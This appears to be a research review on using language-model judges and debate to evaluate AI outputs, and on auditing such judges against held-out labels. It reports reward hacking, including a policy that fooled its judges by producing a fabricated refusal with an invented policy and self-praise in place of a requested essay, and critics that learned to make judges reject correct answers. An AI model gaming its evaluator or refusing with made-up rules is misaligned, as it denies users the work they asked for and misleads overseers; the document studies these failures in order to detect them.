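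| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | AIME-style maths, with room to improve | Harder part of the MATH dataset, much of it already within the policy's ability | Code, puzzles and proofs that the solver usually failed |
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-35B with one-word verdicts |
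| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N selection |
| Effect of debate on accuracy | Slightly higher peak that lasted | Higher than without a critic | Usually higher, with little gain from optimising the critic |

A solver can learn from a judge that rejects many correct answers, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.30 more on average than a wrong one, so the solver can keep improving, though more slowly. However, the judge's acceptance rate would no longer be a useful measure of the solver's accuracy.

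Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to task difficulty. The Qwen policy could already solve and assess most of the MATH problems, so the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. On problems this easy, a critic often has no real error to find and can earn a reward only by bluffing.

The looser limit on critiques may also explain the difference, since 768 tokens is room for several times as many words as Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their own unrestricted critics also dominated the game, so the two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the successful DeepMind runs. The judges and policies differed too, and the published result from Wells and colleagues comes from one random seed per setting, so we can't tell from this comparison which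 difference mattered.

### What this means for a model that debates itself

The DeepMind result shows that a solver and critic can share weights and still improve the reward. But the judge was a different model with fixed weights, so Kenton and colleagues did not test a model that both debates itself and judges the debate.

Wells and colleagues came closer by using the starting version of the policy as a frozen judge in some runs. In those runs, debate had no clear advantage over training without a critic, because the judge already recognised correct solutions almost perfectly. The critic still learned to make the judge reject more correct solutions, though more slowly than with the weaker judge. This is evidence that a copy of the policy can also be manipulated, but the task was so easy for this judge that the runs can't show whether a critic would correct its mistakes.

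If the judge also shared weights with the solver and critic during training, every update to them could change its verdicts. The reward offers some protection against general leniency, because the critic loses whatever the solver gains. In a self-rewarding loop without a critic, a more lenient judge raises the reward. But even with a critic, the judge could become inaccurate, either by favouring one player's style or by no longer checking the players' claims. No experiment described here shows what would happen.

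A critic also cannot expose an error that it shares with the solver and the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. In the DeepMind runs, the policy became better at mathematics than the judge, so its critic may have met this condition. When one model plays all three roles, the critic has no such advantage unless its instructions lead it to make checks that the judge would skip.

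DEEVO differs even more from the successful experiment. One model plays every role, and the judge compares two outputs, the format that the DeepMind policy hacked faster. Five generations of prompt search put much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, so the same failure may never appear. But the success of debate training on maths problems with a separate judge is only weak evidence that DEEVO's verdicts are reliable, especially for customer service, where a reply may have no single right answer.

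## Can debate replace human judgement where there is no single right answer?

Developers sometimes use human ratings to estimate a fact and sometimes to learn the raters' opinions. Debate has a much better chance of replacing the first kind of rating than the second.

Suppose a customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The shop allows refunds within 30 days. Two of three staff members count from the order date, get 35 days, and approve a reply that refuses the refund. But the written policy counts from delivery, which was 26 days earlier, so the refund is due. The staff's ratings are a proxy for what the policy says, and a debater who quotes the right clause could lead a judge to a better verdict than the staff majority's.

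Suppose 100 customers report a damaged parcel. Sixty would like a replacement and 40 a refund, but they don't say which in their messages. A model may know from its training that most people want a replacement, and offering one to everybody would please 60 customers. Debating the messages cannot improve on this, because neither debater can tell which customers want a refund. If half the messages contained a decisive clue, such as a mention of a wedding on Saturday, a judge who noticed every clue could please those 50 customers and, by offering the rest a replacement, about 30 more. Debate might help a careless judge notice the clues and get closer to 80, but to please more than that the shop would have to ask the customers.

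A single rating often mixes both kinds of question. A staff member who gives a reply four out of five may be marking the refund deadline and the tone at once. The shop would learn more from separate marks, because it could check the deadline against its policy and would need people to judge the tone.

### Contested facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on factual questions that people have strong opinions about. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Participants judged a claim, questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged it again.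 The consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, and both the debaters and the consultant had relevant sources to cite.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics. Neither the 4.7-point advantage nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether debate helps one group more than the other.

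As in the earlier comparisons with consultancy, the result depends heavily on how often the consultant was wrong. The paper's breakdown implies that people reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time, and beaten it if the consultant had been right more often.

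The same figures show that human approval can be an unreliable measure of truth. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half gave it up. People's confidence was also a poor guide after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate but 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than claiming 50% every time.

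Training on human approval can make this problem worse, because a model can learn to hack a human judge. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that such training made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. So a developer shouldn't reject a debate's verdict on a question of fact merely because human raters disagree with it.

GPT-4o also judged the claims after debates and was about as accurate as the participants, at 69.8%, but it gave the same verdict as the person in only 67.9% of cases. This disagreement matters little for identifying true claims, but if the model were used to predict a particular person's verdict, it would be wrong about a third of the time.

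Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that copied the participants' age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other characteristics. After debates, these judges were more accurate (77% to 79%), but they agreed with the people they were imitating no more often than before (66.1%). Personas did raise agreement after consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A persona can therefore make a judge more accurate after a debate without bringing its verdicts closer to those of the person it imitates.

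### How closely do model judges match people?

For questions of preference, the usual evidence for a model judge is that it agrees with human raters. In an influential early study, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023 and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbots' answers, about as often as people agreed with one another. On MT-Bench, a model judge also rated DEEVO's outputs above its rivals'.

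An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a model can replace a person, because people also disagree with each other, and how much they disagree varies by task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each member of a human panel.

1. Set aside one rater, Ana.
2. For each reply, measure how well Ana's mark agrees with the other raters' marks, and how well the model's mark agrees with them.
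3. Calculate the share of replies on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from Ana's share, because human marks cost more. The model wins against Ana if its own share is significantly larger than the result.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

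Suppose Ana and the model do equally well on 70 of 100 replies, the model does better on 12 and Ana does better on 18. The model's share is 0.82 and Ana's is 0.88. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model wins with a margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23). The model can therefore win even though Ana represents her colleagues better, and the outcome may depend on the margin chosen.

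Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, given the right prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of comparisons and pairs of experts agreed on 66%. The dataset had only 120 comparisons and about two experts for each, so the failure may partly reflect the small sample.

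Results also varied within a single task. One dataset asked people to rate the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other aspects, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. The shop could face a similar problem, because a model that can recognise when a reply is polite may not be able to tell whether it is helpful.

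The original test needs the same raters to mark many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. By default, the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha must stay significantly above 0.67 after the swap.

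Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%). On MultiPref, where people choose between chatbots' answers, human alpha was 0.28, and replacing one of the three people with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. On a dataset about persuasion, human alpha was 0.31, and replacing one person with any of the 11 models tested lowered it to 0.18 or less. No model passed on that dataset. This is a problem for debate, because a judge that misreads what persuades people will poorly predict how they would react to an argument.

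Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets on preferences between generated images, videos and speech fell below that threshold. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision, so most teams can run the test.

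### What average agreement can hide

Both tests measure whether a model can serve as one rater on a panel, but in an optimisation loop the model is usually the only rater. If one of three raters always prefers longer replies, the other two can outvote that rater, but nobody can outvote a model that judges alone.

An average agreement rate does not distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. If Ana and the model each disagree with the panel on 20 of 100 comparisons, both have an agreement rate of 80%, even if Ana's disagreements follow no pattern and the model's all favour the longer reply. An optimisation loop could exploit the model's errors by making replies longer, but it would gain little from Ana's.

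An average can also hide which groups disagree. Omar and colleagues examined DICES-350, a dataset in which raters from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when judges are scored on agreement about categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. This is sensible if the minority is mistaken. But if three of five customers like brisk replies and two like warm ones, the ideal judge always favours brisk replies, and the other two customers never get what they want. For such cases, Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, or using a stricter test that a model fails if it makes the panel agree too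 much.

Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the human raters. If the model and the staff all wrongly count the refund period from the order date, the model will pass both tests and the customer will still be refused a refund. On questions of fact, a team needs to check the model's verdicts against the policy as well as against the raters' judgements.

### Does discussion bring a judge closer to people?

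In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to improve model judges by imitating a panel. Several models with different personas discuss the quality of a response and then evaluate it. This is a discussion among models rather than a debate before a judge. On two benchmark tasks, ChatEval's verdicts matched human assessments better than single judges' verdicts did. Giving every model the same role could worsen performance, and Chan and colleagues consider varied roles essential.

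The benefit may therefore come from variety rather than discussion. Omar and colleagues got some variety without discussion by taking a majority vote over three prompts given to the same model. The vote passed their test in 83 of 201 combinations, compared with 71 to 75 for the individual prompts. Calderon and colleagues had found no such benefit from votes across prompts and models, so the evidence is mixed. To show convincingly that discussion helps, researchers would need to find that it beats a vote among the same varied roles.

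The study of COVID-19 claims compares judge-mediated debate with consultancy more directly. Without personas, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time after a debate and 52.2% after consultancy. But the human judge and GPT-4o had read the same transcript, so debate may have raised agreement just by giving both better evidence about the facts. The result doesn't show that debate would help a model predict which of two polite replies a customer would like.

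### A gold standard that is also a model

Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters to check whether a smaller one was giving undeserved high scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did the same with language-model judges. The tasks were general instructions with no answer key, such as requests for essays, and gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard, scoring responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, then used the small judges to reward three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

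Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. The main reasoning judges learned first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge before the small judge was used to train any policy (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100), and what later happened to the policies.

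| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Never reached a high level |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
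| Qwen3-8B, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

In every case, the training judge's own scores rose close to the maximum. A judge's agreement rate on fixed responses did not predict whether the gold judge's scores would also rise. Training with the highest-agreement judge led to reward hacking, while training with the lowest-agreement judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. This is a strong reason not to choose a training judge by its agreement rate alone.

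Liu and colleagues found by reading the responses that the imitating judges had not solved the problem, although the scores alone suggested they had. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama-3.1-8B policy produced a refusal stating that the platform's policy forbade it. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned essays of exactly this kind. The researchers found the same strategy throughout more than 100 responses.

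The trick fooled the gold judge, even though the judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks because preliminary runs had produced similar ones. Further changes to the instructions didn't help. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part and 86.2% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. It had learned to invent extra requirements that only its own response met.

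A model used as a gold standard can therefore provide evidence of failure more easily than of success. When its scores fall while the training judge's rise, somebody should check the new responses. When both scores rise, the responses may be better, or they may exploit a weakness the two models share. A shared weakness was especially likely in this experiment because the training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. The gold judge's scores and reasoning had shaped the reward, so it was never held out from the loop.

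A few people exposed the failure by reading the outputs. They could see that a user who had asked for an essay hadn't received one, which took no fine judgement of style. If half of a policy's responses contained such a trick, five responses picked at random would include at least one example about 97% of the time. A critic might also have exposed the trick by pointing out that the essay was missing, but Liu and colleagues did not test debate. Subtler failures, such as an essay that flatters the reader or sounds wise but has little substance, would be harder for people or critics to catch.

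### Testing interpretations against the evidence

Some questions about people fall between fact and preference. Whether "nice job" was praise or sarcasm depends on what the speaker meant, which an observer can only infer from the words, the tone and the situation. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained a model on such questions without labels.

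The policy first gives several answers to a question. For each pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the original model writes tests for evidence that would favour one over the other. To separate praise from sarcasm, a test might ask whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. A smile would be a poor test, because it fits both readings. The frozen copy then checks each test against the recording or text, and may abstain. An answer's score is

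share of supporting tests met − share of opposing tests met.

If all three tests for sarcasm succeed and only one of the three for praise does, sarcasm scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and praise scores −0.67. The policy earns a reward for the responses that gave the winning answer. The score doesn't depend on how many responses gave each answer, whereas TTRL rewards the most common answer.

This resembles a debate with only the evidence and no speeches or rebuttals. The most important baseline here is self-judging, in which the same frozen model judges the answers directly. All runs in the table started from Qwen3.5-9B, and the trained results are averages of three runs.

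| Benchmark | Before training | Self-judging | Comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions in videos (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment in videos (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Humour in talks (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| Users' preferences in conversations (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Comparative evidence did best on all four, although its lead on IntentQA was within the variation between runs. The method takes many more model calls than a single direct judgement, and the main comparison doesn't include a self-judge that used the same compute for repeated votes. On videos about sentiment, the verdict was right 54% of the time with one test and 69% with twelve, so part of the benefit comes from averaging many weak signals.

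The improvement on the labelled test questions is better evidence that the verdicts are informative than the method's ability to overturn the self-judge's mistakes, which Ong and colleagues stress. When the self-judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one, comparative evidence reversed the order in 50% of cases on sentiment and 43% on humour. With only two possible answers, a coin toss would reverse about half.

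The gain on PrefEval is by far the largest, partly because users often state their preferences earlier in the conversation, as with the customer who mentions a wedding, and the model has to find and apply them. In single runs, the score fell from 77.8 to 68.5 when the tests examined each answer separately instead of in pairs, and to 46.6 when the tests stayed fixed as the policy's answers changed, which removed nearly all of the gain. A language model also marked the PrefEval answers, so the results on Arena-Hard-V2 are a reason for some caution here.

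Voting did particularly badly on these questions. When the researchers trained on the test questions without labels, the voting method, TTRL, lowered the PrefEval score by 8.2 points with 4 samples per question and by 26.5 points with 16. Comparative evidence raised it by 29 points with 4 samples. A model's most common answer tends to reflect what people usually want, which is the wrong training target when a user has just asked for something else.

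Ong and colleagues warn that their method can entrench the original model's assumptions about what behaviour means, because that model both writes the tests and checks them. If it misreads the humour or politeness of some cultural group, it may write tests that confirm the misreading, with no annotators to object. The researchers did not measure performance separately for different groups, and they consider this necessary before any deployment.

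## How should the verdict be checked against held-out ground truth?

Even a loop that runs without labels needs some held-out labels to check whether its verdicts can be trusted. Neither the judge nor the optimiser should see these labels, and the team should decide before the run what it will measure and which result will stop the run. I would divide the checking into three stages.

| Stage | Outputs to label | What to measure | Decision |
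|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | The starting system's | True-positive and false-positive rates, and the critic's error rate | Whether to use this judge |
| At fixed checkpoints | Fresh ones from the current system | Acceptance, accuracy, both error rates, rank agreement among the leading candidates | Continue or stop |
| Once, at the end | The old and new systems' answers to sealed questions | Difference in accuracy | Whether to deploy |

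### Before the loop

The first stage can rule out a bad judge. If the loop will use debate, the critic should grade the same labelled outputs that the single-pass judge grades, because Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge. In their first Qwen pairing, the critic made about half as many errors as the judge. Around 175 labelled outputs would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

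A good result at this stage is weaker evidence. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* screened eight measurements taken before training to see which best predicted how deeply a policy would fool its judge. Across eight policy–judge pairs, the best measurement correlated with the outcome at 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the judge's AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction in advance and tested it on three new judges. The result was inconclusive and did not favour the new measurement over AUC.

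Zhou suggests multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of the system's answers that are wrong. The product ranks set-ups by risk but does not predict the size of the gap between the verdicts and ground truth. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B at first accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, and self-judging inflated Llama's verdicts less.

### At each checkpoint

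The second stage needs fresh outputs because the loop changes the kind of output the judge evaluates. It should measure the judge's false-positive rate as well as accuracy. When Wang trained the 0.5B policy against Qwen2.5-7B, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47% by step 150. Accuracy was 33% both at the start and at step 150, so on its own it would have suggested only a harmless lack of progress.

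The audits also have to start early. In Wang's 12 pairs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after an average of 13 to 49 steps, so a first audit at step 50 would have come too late for all of them. Other loops will progress at different speeds, but an audit halfway through a run may detect damage only after it has happened.

I would stop the loop and return to the last checkpoint that passed if accuracy falls significantly, or if the false-positive rate rises significantly while accuracy does not. If both rise, somebody should read a sample of the judge's false positives before the run continues. A fall in the judge's acceptance rate is not enough reason to stop, since the solver trained by Wells and colleagues improved even as a harsh critic made the judge reject more correct answers.

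In a prompt search, the judge's most important task is to order the best candidates. The team can run the five prompts the judge ranked highest on the same labelled questions and count how many of the ten pairs it ordered correctly. Random ordering would get five right on average. Including weak prompts would make the judge look better than it is, just as the deliberately inept strategies probably raised the correlation in DebateQD.

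If the order is wrong, correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports this for a set of machine-written summaries, where human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores. Correcting the judge for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, averaged over 20 articles. The correction helped only where longer answers did not also score higher on the ground truth, and a team needs labels to know whether that is true of its task.

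The judge may also change during a run. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that providers update hosted models, sometimes without notice. A team should record the judge's version and have it rescore the original labelled outputs at every checkpoint, which requires no new labels. If its verdicts on those outputs have shifted, the judge has changed. Otherwise, worse verdicts on new outputs mean that the loop has changed the outputs.

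### How many labels a checkpoint needs

Suppose the false-positive rate starts at *p*₁ and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to *p*₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. It needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

wrong answers at the start and as many again at the checkpoint. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 wrong answers.

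Only wrong answers count towards this total. A system that is right 80% of the time gives 200 wrong answers in about 1,000 outputs, so each checkpoint needs about 1,000 labels. At 95% accuracy, each checkpoint would need 4,000 labels, though the judge–truth gap could not exceed 5 points.

On a maths task, somebody writes each correct answer once and a program checks every later output against it, so repeated audits take little work. The shop's staff, however, have to mark each new reply, which would take 33 hours for 1,000 replies at two minutes each. The shop might settle for detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, which requires about 60 wrong answers, or 300 replies.

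Repeated tests need more labels. If a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the requirement to about 333 wrong answers, or roughly 1,700 outputs.

Several answers to one question also provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If there are four answers per question and the judge's verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.5, 200 wrong answers provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones.

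The final sealed test may need the most labels, because the gains from debate can be small. To detect an improvement from 75% to 77%, about the size of the critic's effect in the DeepMind experiment, a team would need about 7,200 questions per system if the two systems answered different questions. If both answered the same questions, and exactly one system was right on 10% of them, about 2,000 questions would be enough.

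### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors can more than double a judge's measured false-positive rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are correct, the judge accepts 95% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones, and staff mistakenly mark 5% of the correct replies as wrong. The staff's list of wrong replies then contains 200 real errors and 40 good replies. The judge accepts 20 of the real errors and 38 of the good replies, so its false-positive rate appears to be 24% (58 of 240) instead of 10%.

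A steady rate of labelling errors would also affect the baseline, so the comparison might still be valid. But the optimisation loop can change the error rate. In Wang's runs with Qwen3-0.6B as the judge, the policy usually put a marker before its final answer during the first 50 steps, but almost never did in the next 50. A program that relied on the marker would have started rejecting correct answers. When the marker was missing, Wang's program took the last number in the solution, which mostly worked. A check covered 300 answers from runs where the format had changed, all of which the program had marked wrong and the judge had accepted. The program had mislabelled 17 of them, 12 of which came from a single policy–judge pair.

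A model may also have written some of the supposed ground truth. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the rest. The judge's 51.9% agreement with those labels is therefore mostly agreement between two models, as the paper acknowledges. Such labels can be useful, but they are not held-out ground truth, because the two models may share errors.

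### Correcting for the judge's errors

A team that knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true accuracy from the acceptance rate by rearranging the formula given near the start:

accuracy = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

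Suppose the judge accepts 80% of outputs, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The estimated accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 77%. If the loop has pushed the false-positive rate up to 60%, the same 80% acceptance implies an accuracy of (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 57%. A team that measured the judge's error rates only before the run would overestimate accuracy by 20 points.

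The error can be much larger, as Zhou's results show. Before training, the Qwen judge accepted 71.6% of answers, with a false-positive rate of 65.1% and a discrimination of 0.313. From these figures, the formula estimates accuracy at 21%, which matches the accuracy on Zhou's hidden check. After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers. With the error rates from before training, the formula estimates accuracy at 92%, but the true accuracy was still 20%.

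The correction also becomes unstable when the judge discriminates poorly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) defines discrimination, *J*, as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and shows that an outdated error rate distorts the estimate in proportion to 1/*J*, while the variance grows as 1/*J*². A one-point error in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by 1.5 points when *J* is 0.65, but by 17 points when *J* is 0.06, roughly where Zhou's judge ended. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two systems. If the judge is more lenient with the new system's style, the correction can make that leniency look like an improvement.

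Two refinements help if the labels are recent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates, and shows how to divide the labelling effort between the two rates to make the interval as short as possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the rates differ between kinds of output, so the shop could use separate rates for refund questions and complaints.

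### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. Here the predictions are the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge has marked *N* outputs without labels and *n* outputs with labels. With 1 for accepted or correct and 0 otherwise, the estimated accuracy is

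*θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*],

where *f* is the judge's verdict, *X̃ᵢ* an unlabelled output, *Xᵢ* a labelled one and *Yᵢ* its label. The first term is the acceptance rate on the unlabelled outputs. The second is the judge–truth gap on the labelled ones, so the method measures the gap and subtracts it.

For example, the judge from the first table accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Staff mark 500 replies and find 60% correct, while the judge accepts 66% of them, which is 6 points too high. The judge accepts 68% of 10,000 unmarked replies, so the estimated share of correct replies is 68 − 6 = 62%.

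The 95% interval is

*θ* ± 1.96 √(σ²_gap / *n* + σ²_verdict / *N*),

where σ²_gap is the variance of verdict minus label and σ²_verdict is the variance of the verdicts. In the example this is ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.3 points from the 500 labels alone. A weighted average of the two estimates does better still. The best weights here give 61.2% ± 3.4 points, about as precise as 790 labels with no judge.

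The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge makes the interval wider. In its basic form, the method requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs to be random samples from the same source, so labels from the start of the run cannot correct verdicts on outputs from the end. The judge must also be independent of the labels, so a team that used these 500 replies to adjust its judge's instructions would need other labelled replies for the estimate.

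### How many labels a judge can save

A handful of labels may not be enough, even when a judge can verify an unlimited number of outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, no unbiased method can make *n* labels worth more than 2*n*, however many verdicts it uses.

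The limit comes from the correlation *ρ* between verdicts and truth. Labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times their number, and Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 under the condition above. For accept-or-reject verdicts, *ρ* is the Matthews correlation, which some teams already record. The judge in the example has a Matthews correlation of 0.62, so its verdicts can make each label worth at most 1.63. The two-for-one limit doesn't even apply to this judge, which agrees with the truth on 82% of outputs while the system is right on 60%, yet it still saves less than half of the labels.

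A high agreement rate is weak evidence of how much ground-truth checking a judge can save. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge will agree with the ground truth 82% of the time, and its acceptance rate will equal the system's true accuracy, but its verdicts will give no information about which answers are right.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with accept-or-reject verdicts, the best possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead increased the saving slightly. The proof assumes that the team labels outputs at random. A better way of choosing which outputs to label might save more, although the paper's tests suggest it rarely does for the strongest systems.

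The limit is higher when checking is easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it rises to a factor of four. From the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report for Gemini on the puzzles, I calculate that single-pass verdicts could make each label worth about 1.3 labels, and verdicts after a debate about 3. These figures are rough because they come from only 120 puzzles, but they suggest that a debate which improves the verdicts would also reduce the number of labels an audit needs.

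Dorner and colleagues also show that when a loop succeeds and the system becomes more accurate than its judge, the judge's scores can be misleading. Suppose the judge answers a two-option question itself and accepts only matching answers. A system then loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Among systems that are right wherever the judge is right, this completely reverses the ranking.

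### When held-out labels stop being held out

Once a team uses labels to make a choice, those labels are no longer independent evidence of how good the choice is. Suppose 20 prompts are all 80% accurate, and a team picks the one that scores highest on 500 labelled questions. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the winner would score about 83%, and the extra 3 points would be luck. The search for the best step to stop training used labels this way, and so did Wu and colleagues when they chose a final prompt by its score on development questions. Both uses are sensible, but the team needs other labels to measure the result.

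The problem grows when each choice depends on earlier scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with random data. The researchers generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. They picked the attributes most correlated with the label in training, then kept those that also had a large correlation in the same direction on the held-out set. A classifier using up to 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets.

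Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Each time the analyst requests a measurement, such as the accuracy of a new prompt, the program does the following.

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the training answer.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer plus noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
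4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the analyst learns very little about the held-out set unless the training answer was misleading. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out examples. *The Generic Holdout* reports that this number grows only linearly with ordinary repeated use.

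These growth rates omit large constants. To keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, a team using Thresholdout would need on the order of ln(100/0.05) / 0.05², or about 3,000, held-out labels under the theorem behind it, even with a budget of one. That figure leaves out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A label-free loop also has no labelled training set for step 1, so the team would have to split its labels in two. Few teams with 1,000 labels could use the method and keep its guarantee.

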